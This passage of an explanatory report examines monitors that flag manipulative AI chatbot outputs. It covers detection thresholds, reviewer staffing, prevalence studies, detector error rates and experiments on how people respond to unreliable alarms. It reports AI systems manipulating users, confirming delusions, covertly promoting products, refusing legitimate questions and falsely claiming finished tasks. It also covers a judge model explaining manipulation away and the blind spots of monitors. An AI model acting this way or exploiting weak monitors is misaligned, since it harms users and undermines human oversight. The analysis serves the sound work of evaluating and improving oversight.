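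Suppose the manipulation monitor automatically blocked every output that scored 4 or more. It would stop 159 manipulative outputs and wrongly block 32 harmless ones. Reviewers with time for 1,000 flags could then work further down the ranking, which would raise the total number of manipulative outputs stopped from 405 to about 432. The operator would have to decide whether stopping 27 more manipulative outputs was worth blocking 32 harmless outputs.

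Muric and Minton's rule treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If letting a manipulative reply through were 50 times as bad as blocking a good one, the software's choice would be hardest when the probability of manipulation was about 2%, and reviewers should focus on replies near that probability instead. Their model also assumes that reviewers are always right and that the detector's probabilities are accurate. In simulations under these assumptions, they found that extra review brings little benefit beyond a certain point.

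Another complication is that the output most likely to be manipulative may not be the one most worth reviewing. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, make this argument about wrong answers from language models. They propose ranking answers by

review value = probability that the answer is wrong × how readily a reviewer can correct it × severity / cost of review

Suppose one flag has a 60% chance of being mild flattery, and another has a 20% chance of being pressure to hand over savings. If the pressure would do ten times as much harm as the flattery, the second flag's expected harm is more than three times as great (0.2 × 10 = 2, compared with 0.6 × 1 = 0.6). A reviewer should open the second flag first if both take equally long to review and the harm is equally easy to put right. But if the user has already transferred the money, intervening may achieve little,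 and the flattery flag could come first.

Park and colleagues tested their formula on 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims. The researchers had deliberately introduced errors into half of them. With a budget to review 144 answers, ranking by risk and ranking by review value found almost the same number of wrong answers. But only about 43 of the wrong answers selected by risk could be corrected by applying a fixed rule to the available evidence, compared with about 102 of those selected by review value. After those corrections, 88% of all the wrong answers remained with risk ranking and 72% with review-value ranking. Ranking by review value also did better with budgets to review 5%, 10% and 40% of the answers, and when as few as 5% of the answers were wrong.

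Despite the improvement, the severity-weighted share of wrongness left unreviewed rose from 55% to 67%, because the review-value ranking favoured errors that were easy to correct, such as altered numbers, and these were among the least serious. The ranking selected none of the answers that overstated the scope of a finding. A manipulation monitor that favoured cases that are quick to settle could likewise push gradual pressure over a long conversation to the bottom of the queue.

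The experiment shows that a formula of this kind can change which errors get fixed, but it doesn't show how much human reviewers would gain. Park and colleagues used no human reviewers and chose the values for severity and ease of correction themselves. When they raised both components of their ease-of-correction score by 0.2, the advantage disappeared.

### Can the operator hire more reviewers?

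A critic could object that operators choose their review capacity. If missing manipulation does serious harm, the operator should hire enough reviewers, manage their fatigue, and set the threshold by harm alone. Accepting a threshold that misses more manipulation because staff are limited could make an understaffed service look well designed.

The cost rule partly supports this objection. Suppose the million outputs in the example are one day's traffic, each flag takes five minutes to review, and reviewers work eight-hour days. Reviewing 1,000 flags takes about 10 reviewers, reviewing everything that scores above 2.5 takes 72, and reviewing everything above 1.5 takes 705. If reviewers judge every flag correctly, increasing their number from 10 to 72 catches 286 more cases a day and adds about 1.7 hours of review per extra case. Increasing it from 72 to 705 catches another 242 and adds about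 21 hours per extra case. An operator who thinks a miss is as bad as 83 wasted hours should therefore hire all 705.

Hiring more reviewers solves a shortage of time, but it doesn't change the share of flags that are false. At the 1.5 threshold, that share is 98.6% whether the operator employs 10 reviewers or 705. If reviewers heed flags at a rate equal to precision, which is 1.4% here, all 705 together will still catch only about 13 cases.

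The objection therefore depends on whether operators can keep reviewers attentive when nearly every flag is false. Some experiments suggest they can. When Manzey and colleagues let participants look up whether an alarm was true, participants checked most alarms and ignored very few, even when only one in ten was true. A reviewer who can read the whole conversation is in a somewhat similar position. But a check in the experiment took about eight seconds and always gave the right answer, whereas deciding whether a reply is manipulative takes longer, and reviewers can get it wrong. Checking alarms also meant that participants got less done on another task.

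Wickens and Colcombe also found benefits from a more sensitive alarm. Student pilots did a tracking task while watching for aircraft on a collision course. When they lowered the alert's threshold so that it produced four false alarms for every miss, the pilots complied with it less, but their accuracy and tracking both improved. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that there is a case for accepting more false alarms because misses have serious consequences. But about half of the aircraft in the experiment were on a collision course, and 72% of the more sensitive alerts were true. The result is a good reason not to raise thresholds automatically whenever people complain of false alarms, but it is weak evidence about a monitor whose flags are true 1.4% of the time.

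The harm that manipulative outputs could cause should guide how many reviewers the operator hires and how much it spends on helping them check flags. Until those reviewers are in place and the operator has evidence that they stay attentive, a threshold set for them will catch fewer cases than one set for the current staff.

### What to measure

The operator needs to know how quickly reviewers' performance falls as flags become less reliable. If reviewers uphold 90% of true flags at the 3.5 threshold, they catch 278 cases. The 2.5 threshold catches more only if they uphold over 40% of its true flags, and the 1.5 threshold only if they uphold over 30%. Finding out whether they do requires several measurements:

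- the share of flags that reviewers open, and how long each takes, including difficult cases
- the share of true flags that they uphold after opening them, at several levels of precision
- the share of false flags that they uphold by mistake, and whether these are the same harmless outputs that get the highest scores from the detector
- how all of these change over a shift and over several months, and when the workload increases

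The operator should measure how often reviewers open flags separately from how accurately they judge the ones they open. More staff may help if flags remain unopened, but not if reviewers open true flags and wrongly dismiss them.

The second measurement is difficult at low thresholds because so few flags are true. At 1.4% precision, a second team would have to re-examine 1,000 flags to find about 14 true ones, too few for a reliable estimate. Adding known examples of manipulation to the queue gives more data but also makes true flags more common. Adding 50 to every 1,000 flags would raise precision from 1.4% to about 6%, which might make reviewers more attentive than usual.

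## How often AI outputs manipulate and how well detectors find them

The bell-curve example assumed that one output in a thousand is manipulative and that the detector separates manipulative from harmless outputs by three standard deviations. The prevalence is a reasonable guess for severe cases in ordinary chatbot use, though far too low for some topics. The separation is optimistic for a general-purpose language model that isn't given the kind of manipulation in advance.

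### Prevalence in ordinary conversations

The best evidence on prevalence comes from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values.

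A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations with no apparent relevance, such as routine technical work, and conversations in which the user had malicious aims, leaving about 110,000. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe.

The most common severe problem was potential for reality distortion, the paper's term for the risk of false beliefs. For example, a chatbot might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot. This problem appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases.

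About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with roughly 5% for healthcare and under 1% for software development. Software made up about 40% of all use, which helps explain why the overall rate is low.

Disempowerment potential overlaps with manipulation but is not the same thing. If a user asks for a message to send to a partner and copies it word for word, the study may count that as potential for distorted action, although the chatbot has not bypassed anyone's reasoning. Telling a frightened user that a technical glitch proves they are under surveillance is much closer to manipulation, because it misrepresents the evidence and reinforces a harmful belief. A misleading sales pitch could be manipulative without being serious enough for the study's severe category. The 0.076% figure is therefore only a stand-in for how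 common manipulation is. It is also a share of conversations, whereas many monitors score individual replies.

Users tended to like the conversations that the classifier flagged. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was above average even when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but it fell below average when they seemed to regret acting on the chatbot's advice or moral judgements. An operator therefore can't rely on complaints to find what a monitor misses.

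In the same sample, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. Users may have changed how they used the chatbot, or different users may have started leaving ratings. Either way, a prevalence estimate from one year may not hold the next.

Estimates also depend on which behaviour researchers count. Software conversations had little disempowerment potential, but *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions in a public collection of work by AI coding agents. Overselling includes misleading claims about results, such as declaring an unfinished task complete. Prevalence would be much higher for a monitor that covered such claims than for one limited to the severe distortions in the Claude.ai study.

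### Correcting the estimate for classifier errors

A classifier that makes mistakes can produce a misleading prevalence estimate. The share of conversations that it flags includes both true and false positives:

measured prevalence = true prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − true prevalence) × false positive rate

Solving for true prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

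Sharma and colleagues do not report a false positive rate for severe reality distortion, so the next table uses assumed rates. It also assumes that the whole process catches 90% of real cases.

| Assumed false positive rate | True prevalence if the measured rate is 0.076% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.084% |
| 0.01% | 0.073% |
| 0.05% | 0.029% |
| 0.07% | 0.007% |
| 0.076% | 0% |

If the detector wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless conversations, or one in 2,000, the true prevalence would be less than half the measured 0.076%. A false positive rate of 0.076% would account for every case.

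The study's validation was too small to rule this out. A human labeller rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one severity level 96% of the time. Even a classifier that flagged none of 50 harmless conversations could plausibly have a false positive rate as high as 6%.

Rating conversations one severity level too high or too low can greatly distort the count for a rare category. The analysis of reality distortion covered about 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential, and the 0.076% figure corresponds to about 1,140 severe ones. If the model had wrongly rated one in ten moderate cases as severe, those mistakes would make up more than half of the severe total.

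The initial screening makes the estimate more credible. A harmless conversation had to pass both models to become a false positive, and the first let through only about 7% of all conversations. For false positives to account for the whole 0.076%, the second model would have had to wrongly grade as severe about 1% of the conversations it saw. Model-written summaries of the severe cases also describe recognisable problems, including chatbots endorsing persecution stories and users' claims to be prophets, but the researchers warn that these summaries were not always faithful to the conversations.

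Missed cases, however, lower the estimate. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the screening model discarded about 12% of those the full classifier rated moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues say their figures give a broad picture rather than precise estimates.

False positives affect the 8% figure for relationship conversations much less. With a false positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 90%, the corrected prevalence would still be 7.9%. The same false positive rate could explain every apparent case in software conversations. To estimate a rare harm, an operator therefore needs either a very large sample of harmless conversations to measure the classifier's false positive rate, or human checks on a sample of the cases it flags.

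### Prevalence when a model has a covert goal

A chatbot's instructions can make manipulation much more common. In nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, Akbulut and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro try to influence participants' views on public policy, investments and health supplements. Some participants talked to a model that was told to use particular manipulative cues in pursuit of a covert goal. Others talked to a model that had a covert goal but was not told to manipulate, and was told not to deceive or invent misinformation. A control group read cards arguing for one side.

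In the public policy conversations, 30.3% of responses contained at least one of the eight cues when the instructions called for them, compared with 8.8% when the model had only the covert goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear, attacks on groups of people and appeals to guilt.

The 8.8% figure is over a hundred times the rate of severe reality distortion on Claude.ai, but the two aren't directly comparable. The 8.8% is a share of responses rather than conversations, includes cues that may be mild, and comes from a model with a hidden aim. It is more relevant to a company that instructs its chatbot to sell a product or win support for a cause. Such a company should not use a prevalence estimate from a general assistant. Simulated conversations may also give a poor estimate, since they produced higher rates than conversations with real participants.

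These results depend on the judge, the language model that detected the cues. On clear examples labelled by outside experts, it had an accuracy of 94.8%, a precision of 92.8% and a sensitivity of 93.8%, which imply a false positive rate of about 4.6%. If the same error rates applied to the responses in the study, the Rogan–Gladen correction would reduce 8.8% to about 4.7%, but 30.3% only to about 29%. This calculation is rough because the experts labelled individual cues, while a response with none of the eight cues gives the judge eight opportunities for a false positive.

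The judge did much worse on difficult examples. The researchers collected responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, leaving out obvious negatives, and had two people label each response. Against those labels, the updated judge had an accuracy of 57.3% and a precision of 69.9%. A monitor's review queue would contain many such cases.

Experts then labelled a small number of the difficult responses. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15 with the judge and −0.046 with laypeople, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Akbulut and colleagues see the difference as a sign that the judge had learned a more stable standard than the laypeople had. But 0.15 is very low, partly because the researchers had selected cases that were hard to classify.

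More cues did not reliably mean more influence. On public policy, 56% of eligible participants strengthened their initial view after talking to the model explicitly told to manipulate, compared with 55% for the model with only a covert goal and 47% for the cards. In each AI group, about 15% donated part of their bonus to a related cause. In finance and health, explicit manipulation did increase some changes of belief. Individual cues had no significant association with what participants did, such as signing a petition or donating.

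An operator who wants to prevent harm therefore needs to consider what an output encourages the user to do, as well as how many manipulative phrases it contains.

### Testing detectors on ten kinds of hidden influence

Researchers have been proposing detectors for manipulative AI outputs for several years. *Resistance Against Manipulative AI* (Wilczyński, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and Biecek, 2024) suggested a classifier called a "Manipulation Fuse" as an immediate measure, with public education about AI as the long-term answer.

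Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested how well such detection works. They defined ten categories of what they call hidden intentions, covert agendas that steer a user's beliefs or actions:

- strategic vagueness, which avoids any claim that someone could check
- false authority, such as invented credentials
- excessive caution, which blocks legitimate questions
- invented consensus, such as an unfounded claim that most people agree
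- unsafe coding advice
- covert promotion of products
- covert promotion of political views
- selective personalisation, which flatters users or reinforces what they already believe
- emotional manipulation
- disinformation and bias

Some of these fit the usual definition of manipulation better than others. Insecure code can result from incompetence, and an overcautious refusal may not be an attempt to influence anyone. The average results therefore cover more than detecting guilt trips or false urgency.

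The researchers first confirmed that deployed models produce outputs in all ten categories. They gave three models five prompts per category, chosen to bring out the behaviour, and every model produced at least one example. When a user who felt fat admitted to ordering a family-size pizza, Grok 3 described the user as "drowning in grease and self-indulgence". The test did not measure how common such outputs are.

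For the main test, the researchers needed outputs whose correct labels they already knew, so they instructed two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama3.2-3B, to show a particular behaviour on one topic and answer normally on others. For example, one version was told to promote Mercedes when asked about cars, and another to promote Lenovo when asked about laptops. The researchers created 400 prompts for each category, half of which triggered the behaviour, or 4,000 in total.

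Three annotators checked 10% of the outputs without knowing the intended labels. Their majority verdict matched the intended label for 87.5% to 100% of outputs, depending on the category. Agreement was lowest for unsafe coding and excessive caution, so some apparent detector errors in those categories may be labeling errors.

Srivastav and colleagues trained a conventional classifier for each category on numerical representations of the text. These classifiers worked well on new examples from the same topic, but for several categories their F1 fell below 0.15 when the same behaviour appeared on a different topic. They also flagged harmless answers, such as a factual description of extremist views, that shared vocabulary with manipulative ones.

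### Results for language-model judges

The researchers then tried language models as judges. They gave the judge either a definition of the category it was looking for or only a general instruction to detect hidden manipulation. The test with the general instruction is closer to the situation of an operator who doesn't know what will go wrong.

The next table gives the average error rates of five judges. The last column comes from applying Bayes' rule to the results obtained without a definition, assuming a prevalence of 0.076%.

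| Judge | False positives / misses with a definition | False positives / misses without one | Precision without a definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10% / 12% | 19% / 20% | 0.32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% / 18% | 10% / 27% | 0.55% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 8% / 15% | 4% / 40% | 1.1% |
| o3 | 10% / 22% | 3% / 52% | 1.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15% / 7% | 66% / 2% | 0.11% |

Without a definition of manipulation, OpenAI's o3 rarely flagged harmless outputs but missed more than half of the manipulative ones, while Claude Opus 4 caught almost all of the manipulative outputs but flagged two-thirds of the harmless ones. If 0.076% of outputs were manipulative, an output flagged by Opus 4 would have only a 0.11% chance of being manipulative.

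Much of this difference may come from where each judge sets its threshold. In the bell-curve model, the error rates imply that manipulative and harmless outputs are about 1.8 standard deviations apart for o3 and 1.6 for Opus 4, with the other three judges between 1.7 and 2.0. All five therefore seem to distinguish the two kinds of output about equally well, but o3 behaves as if it had a high threshold and Opus 4 as if it had a low one. The calculation is approximate because each error rate is an average over ten very different categories.

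If a judge outputs only yes or no, the operator can't directly adjust its threshold. Asking for a graded score would help, unless many outputs get the same score. Operators should be cautious about choosing a model because it had fewer false positives in a published test, since another model might do just as well with a different threshold.

Giving a judge the definition of the right category raised the separation to between about 2.1 and 2.5 standard deviations, still well short of the three in the example. At a prevalence of 0.076%, precision would remain below 1% for all five judges.

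Srivastav and colleagues also gave three judges all ten definitions at once. For GPT-5.4, this reduced misses from 27% to 18% but raised false positives from 10% to 21%. Its F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.78 on the balanced test set, but at a prevalence of 0.076%, its precision would fall from 0.55% to 0.30%. The longer prompt seems mainly to have lowered GPT-5.4's threshold for flagging, which can raise F1 when half of the outputs are manipulative.

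Error rates also vary widely between categories. Without a definition, GPT-5.4 missed nearly all of the strategic vagueness but only 4% of the political manipulation. For emotional manipulation, which is especially relevant to companion chatbots, it had a false positive rate of 13% and a miss rate of 10%. At 0.076% prevalence, its precision would be about 0.5%, close to the figure for the average across categories.

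### What these error rates would mean in use

If GPT-5.4 judged a million outputs, of which 760 were manipulative, it would catch about 555 and miss about 205. It would also flag about 100,000 harmless outputs, so about one flag in 181 would be correct. Reviewing every flag for five minutes would take about 8,400 hours.

For half of the flags to be true at the same sensitivity, the false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.056%. In the bell-curve model, this would require increasing the separation from 1.9 to 3.9 standard deviations. If the operator raised the threshold instead of improving the detector, precision would reach 50% only when the detector caught about 0.5% of manipulative outputs. Estimates this far into the tail are unreliable, but they show that changing the threshold cannot make up for such weak separation.

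Precision would be much higher if the target were more common. A monitor of relationship conversations that counted moderate cases might find that 8% of outputs were manipulative. With the same error rates, GPT-5.4 would then have a precision of 39%, assuming it judged real relationship conversations equally well. Some of the moderate cases counted as true flags might need no action. Even so, the choice of conversations and the definition of a true case could change precision far more than switching from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4.

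GPT-4.1 and o3 made no mistakes on invented consensus when given a definition, but that category had only about 200 harmless outputs, too few to rule out an actual false positive rate of 1.5%. At that rate and a prevalence of 0.076%, only about 5% of flags would be correct.

### How far the results apply to newer monitors

Srivastav and colleagues consider their test a best case for detection because each example was a single exchange with overt manipulation. Real manipulation may be subtler or build up over many turns. A monitor may also have to recognise forms that nobody has defined yet.

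Other features of the test may make detectors look worse than they would be in use. If a judge correctly flagged a second, unintended kind of manipulation, the test could count that flag as a false positive. The harmless answers came from small models, which may write insecure code without being told to. The judges worked from a prompt, with no training on the operator's own data. GPT-5.4 was the newest model tested, and developers have since released more capable ones.

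More capable models were not reliably better in the test. When neither model was given a definition, GPT-5.4 had fewer false positives than GPT-4.1 but more misses. Models that reason at length before answering had no consistent advantage. These results are a reason to test a new model before trusting it as a monitor, but they are not a basis for predicting how well a later generation will do.

Two studies of related tasks suggest that detection depends on the method as well as the model. *FACTWASH* (2026) tested whether language models could spot AI-written memories that restated hearsay as fact. When a model was asked to judge whether realistic examples would mislead someone, it missed 14 of the 20 that a human labeller had flagged. Switching the judge from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Sonnet 5 narrowed the gap with a purpose-built check but did not close it. The judge tended to approve a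 memory if it kept the central claim, even when it left out the uncertainty around that claim. A different prompt might have worked better.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked at AI agents that falsely claimed to have completed a task. A small detector trained for this purpose found 72% of the false claims when it could flag 10% of cases. The best language-model judge found 13%, hardly better than choosing cases at random. The trained detector was also far faster. Each method caught some cases that the other missed.

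About half of the trained detector's flags were correct, but the reported figures imply that false claims made up about 7% of cases. At a prevalence of 0.076%, the same error rates would give a precision of only about 1%, so about 99 in 100 flags would be false. A specialised detector can still greatly reduce the number of misses for a given workload.

### Do people agree on what is manipulative?

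Measuring a detector's accuracy requires correct labels, but people often disagree about whether an output is manipulative. Researchers usually report their level of agreement using kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Study | Who labelled the examples | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| *MentalManip* (2024) | 17 students, on conversations | 0.596 |
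| *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) | 5 students, on conversations among several people | 0.429 |
| Srivastav and colleagues | 3 AI security researchers, on the ten categories | 0.47 to 0.97 |
| *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026) | 2 graduate students, on information manipulation | 0.782 |

These studies suggest that some kinds of manipulation are easier to recognise than others. Students in *SELF-PERCEPT* found anger and shaming fairly easy to identify but had trouble with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. Srivastav and colleagues' annotators agreed almost perfectly on invented consensus but much less on unsafe coding. The studies used different material and questions, so their figures don't show that people are getting better at the task.

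Clear definitions and more context may help too. The annotators in *What People Choose Not to Say* saw all the evidence used to create the original labels, and they agreed on 83 of 100 examples. A reviewer who sees only one reply has less evidence, particularly if the reply misleads by leaving something out.

When few flags are true, even moderate disagreement between reviewers can mean that most of the flags they uphold are false. Suppose half the examples in a set are manipulative, and two reviewers each make independent mistakes at the same rate on both kinds of example. A kappa of 0.596 would then mean that each reviewer is wrong about 11% of the time. If such a reviewer checked flags from GPT-5.4, of which 0.55% were true, the reviewer would uphold most of the true flags but also about 11% of the false ones. Only about 4% of the upheld flags would be true.

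Requiring a second reviewer to agree would raise that share to about 25%. It would also lose about 22% of the true flags, compared with 11% for one reviewer. The benefit would be smaller in practice because two people often find the same cases confusing.

Expert disagreement also limits what a detector test can establish, because calling a flag on a disputed borderline case a false positive is partly a policy decision. Operators can leave such cases out when measuring a detector's basic competence, but they still need to decide how reviewers should handle them. Otherwise, two reviewers using the same threshold will enforce different standards.

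### Can manipulative outputs mislead reviewers?

A reviewer may also misjudge an output because it is persuasive. Wen and colleagues (2025) raised an early form of this concern in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, so it can reward a convincing wrong answer if raters can't distinguish it from a correct one. Srivastav and colleagues cite the work as evidence that models can become overly persuasive when defending incorrect claims.

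The Claude.ai ratings suggest that user approval has a similar weakness. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people will favour and helps train chatbots. They had it choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to bring out disempowering behaviour. Its choices didn't make disempowering answers much more or less common. Neither user ratings nor this model would dependably replace a manipulation monitor.

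Reviewers have some advantages over users, because they know that a monitor has flagged the reply and usually have no personal stake in the conversation. However, a warning does not guarantee that someone will resist manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposes an AI system's manipulative tactics to users. Among 1,927 user messages from the group that had this help, 38.8% were ordinary, cooperative replies with no sign of resistance. Some of those replies may have been reasonable, and the participants were not professional reviewers.

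An AI judge's explanation may also mislead reviewers. Srivastav and colleagues inspected the reasoning of one judge, Qwen QwQ-32B, and found that it often explained manipulative responses away as benign. A reviewer who reads such an explanation first may accept it, especially after dozens of false flags. Operators can test for this by having one group of reviewers read the explanation before judging the conversation and another group read it afterwards, then comparing how many known manipulative outputs each group identifies.

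## Experiments on how people respond to unreliable alarms

The discouraged reviewers in the staffing example acted on a share of flags equal to the monitor's precision. Psychologists have tested whether real people behave like this by giving volunteers alarms of varying reliability. When many of the alarms are false, volunteers tend to respond late or not at all. This is called the cry-wolf effect. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a dissertation on such experiments, traces the name to a 1984 book by Breznitz.

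*System operator response to warnings of danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) measured how long people took to respond to warnings. According to Manzey and colleagues, people in that experiment mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were true, but clearly slowed down when only 25% were. In the bell-curve example, precision is 57% at the 3.5 threshold and 10% at 2.5, so only the 3.5 threshold would be in the range where people responded quickly. The precision at which people slow down probably differs between tasks, since it should depend on how much harm a late response does.

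### Probability matching

Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, had 138 students work on computer tasks while alarms went off. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% responded to nearly all of the alarms or nearly none. Making the alarms more urgent or the computer tasks harder changed response rates only modestly.

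Probability matching is a poor strategy for people who can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 100 alarms go off and 25 are true. Someone who answers a random 25 of the 100 will answer about 6 true alarms and miss the other 19. The table counts each unnecessary response as one unit of loss.

| | True alarms answered | False alarms answered | Total cost if a miss costs 2 | Total cost if a miss costs 10 |
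|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all | 25 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Answer a quarter | 6 | 19 | 56 | 206 |
| Answer none | 0 | 0 | 50 | 250 |

Answering only a quarter of the alarms is never the best option. Each alarm has the same 25% chance of being true, so if one is worth answering, they all are. They are worth answering when a miss is more than three times as bad as an unnecessary response.

The first of Manzey and colleagues' four experiments suggests that fewer people match probabilities than the averages imply. In a simulated chemical plant, 56 students did mental arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system flagged containers as faulty. The students could not check the alarms. The detector was equally good in every group, but the share of faulty containers ranged from 5% to 81%, so precision ranged from 10% to 90%.

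At low precision, average response rates looked much like probability matching. But of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them and three responded to practically all. The remaining 16 fell in between and generally responded more often than matching would predict. For example, these students responded to 20% of alarms when 10% were true, and to 66% when half were true.

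An operator should therefore look at each reviewer's record as well as the team's average. A team that acts on 16% of its flags might consist of people who each act on about one flag in six, or of one diligent reviewer and five who dismiss every flag, including the true ones.

Before the main trials, the researchers told the students exactly how often the alarm was right and wrong. Students lost two points for either a miss or a false alarm, so when precision was below 50%, ignoring every alarm gave the best expected score. It also freed up time, and students with less reliable alarms completed more supply orders. Those who ignored their alarms therefore weren't necessarily tired or careless. Manzey and colleagues call this behaviour largely rational, though not from the point of view of safety.

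If misses are much worse than false alarms and nobody can check the alarms, they recommend clear orders to respond to every alarm. The equivalent for a manipulation monitor would be a rule that reviewers must open every flag. This would stop them from skipping flags, but it wouldn't ensure that they read the conversations carefully.

### Do false alarms also affect how people treat silence?

Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, varied how valid a warning was and how close it appeared to the information participants were judging. Participants partly adjusted to the warning's validity, but they kept responding to worthless warnings throughout the experiment, and found them especially hard to ignore when they were integrated with the information. A review tool that highlights suspicious sentences within a transcript might influence reviewers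 in the same way, even if its highlighting is no better than chance.

Meyer's results suggested that compliance (trust in a system's alarms) is separate from reliance (trust in its silence). In theory, compliance should depend on the share of alarms that are true, and reliance on the share of silences that are correct. Manipulation is so rare that nearly all of a monitor's silences are correct. If the two kinds of trust are separate, reviewers could stop trusting the monitor's alarms and still trust its silence.

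*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target under control while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of its safe range in half of the 80 main trials. One group had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, and two had alarms that were right in 60% of trials. After each trial, the screen flashed green or red to show whether the student had responded correctly.

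| Alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Misses | Average time to report a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 seconds |

False alarms reduced compliance. Students whose alarm was prone to false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true one, compared with 0.37 seconds for those whose alarm was prone to misses. Dixon and colleagues think the slower group checked the gauge first. That group still agreed with 93% of true alarms, but also with 35% of false ones.

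False alarms seemed to reduce reliance too. Even before any alarm sounded, students whose alarm was prone to false alarms controlled the drifting target less well than those with the perfect alarm. This suggests that they kept looking at the gauge, even though their alarm never missed a failure and so gave them no reason to look while it was silent. Misses, by contrast, reduced reliance without slowing responses to the alarms that did sound.

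Dixon and colleagues offer several possible explanations. Frequent alarms may be distracting in themselves. False alarms are easier to notice than misses, so they may damage trust in the whole system. Or students may have been looking at the gauge in advance to judge the next alarm faster.

Other results suggest that trust in alarms and trust in silences are separate. Manzey and colleagues found no sign that false alarms made their students less willing to trust a silent alarm. However, the groups with the most false alarms also had the most reliable silences, which could have hidden such an effect. In Schuler's experiment with 125 participants, people adjusted separately to the reliability of alarms and of silences. Dixon and colleagues had about eight students per group, so their evidence for a spillover is only suggestive.

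If false flags do reduce reliance, reviewers might spend time reading conversations that the monitor hasn't flagged. At the 3.5 threshold in the example, only about one unflagged output in 1,400 is manipulative, so at five minutes each, reviewers would need about 120 hours to find one case. A small random sample of unflagged outputs is useful for estimating how much the monitor misses, but reading them out of general distrust would be a slow way to find manipulation.

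### When an unreliable aid is worse than none

Wickens and Dixon, in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), asked how reliable an automated aid must be to improve on people working alone. As Schuler describes it, they collected 35 data points from 20 studies and fitted a line relating the aid's reliability to its effect on performance. The line crossed zero at about 70% reliability. Below that, people judged less accurately with the aid than without it. Reliability explained 41% of the variation, so an aid's effect also depended heavily on other things.

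The 70% figure is not a useful minimum for a manipulation monitor because it counts outputs the monitor correctly leaves unflagged as well as those it correctly flags. When manipulation is rare, almost any monitor reaches 70%. GPT-5.4, judging without a definition of the manipulation, would easily exceed it even though only about one in 181 of its flags would be correct.

Overall reliability also doesn't show which errors an aid makes. The two faulty alarms in Dixon and colleagues' experiment were equally reliable, but the one prone to false alarms did more harm. Students' ability to tell failures from normal readings, measured in standard deviations, was 3.0 with no alarm, 2.6 with the alarm prone to misses and 2.0 with the one prone to false alarms. Only the last was significantly worse than having no alarm.

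The comparison with unaided people is also a problem because no team could read every reply from a popular chatbot. A monitor that makes reviewers less accurate on each conversation could still help them find far more manipulation than they would by reading conversations chosen at random.

Schuler notes that Wickens and Dixon also did not consider in their synthesis whether people could check the aid's advice. Being able to check it makes a large difference to how people respond.

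### When people can check the alarm

Schuler's meta-analysis found that as alarm precision fell, people were less likely to comply without checking. This kind of compliance dropped by roughly seven percentage points for every ten-point fall in precision (a slope of 0.74). But people also checked more often when alarms were less reliable, so someone who stops obeying an alarm may still be paying attention to it.

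In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 students look up whether each alarm was true. Among students whose alarms were true 10% or 30% of the time, only two ignored more than half of their alarms in the second half of the session. Students with the least reliable alarms made the correct decision on 98% of them.

Students with more reliable alarms did worse. When 70% of alarms were true, only 82% of decisions about them were correct, because students more often accepted an alarm without checking it. They seemed more willing to risk an unnecessary response than a miss, even though both lost them the same number of points. If an operator sets a strict threshold and most flags are true, reviewers may likewise uphold flags with little scrutiny and punish harmless replies.

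Because checks took time, students whose alarms were true half the time or less did about a fifth less of their other work. They completed about 61 supply orders, compared with about 75 in the experiment without checks.

To find out what would make people stop checking, Manzey and colleagues then lengthened each check from eight seconds to about 14 for another 60 students. These students checked slightly less often, but the overall pattern barely changed, and only three ignored more than 80% of their alarms.

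Adding a third task had a much larger effect. In a final group of 60 students, the 12 whose alarms were true only 10% of the time ignored most of them, and three of those 12 ignored more than 90%. When 30% of alarms were true, checking was still the students' most common response. Manzey and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Bliss and Dunn (2000) in which a heavier workload also strengthened the cry-wolf effect.

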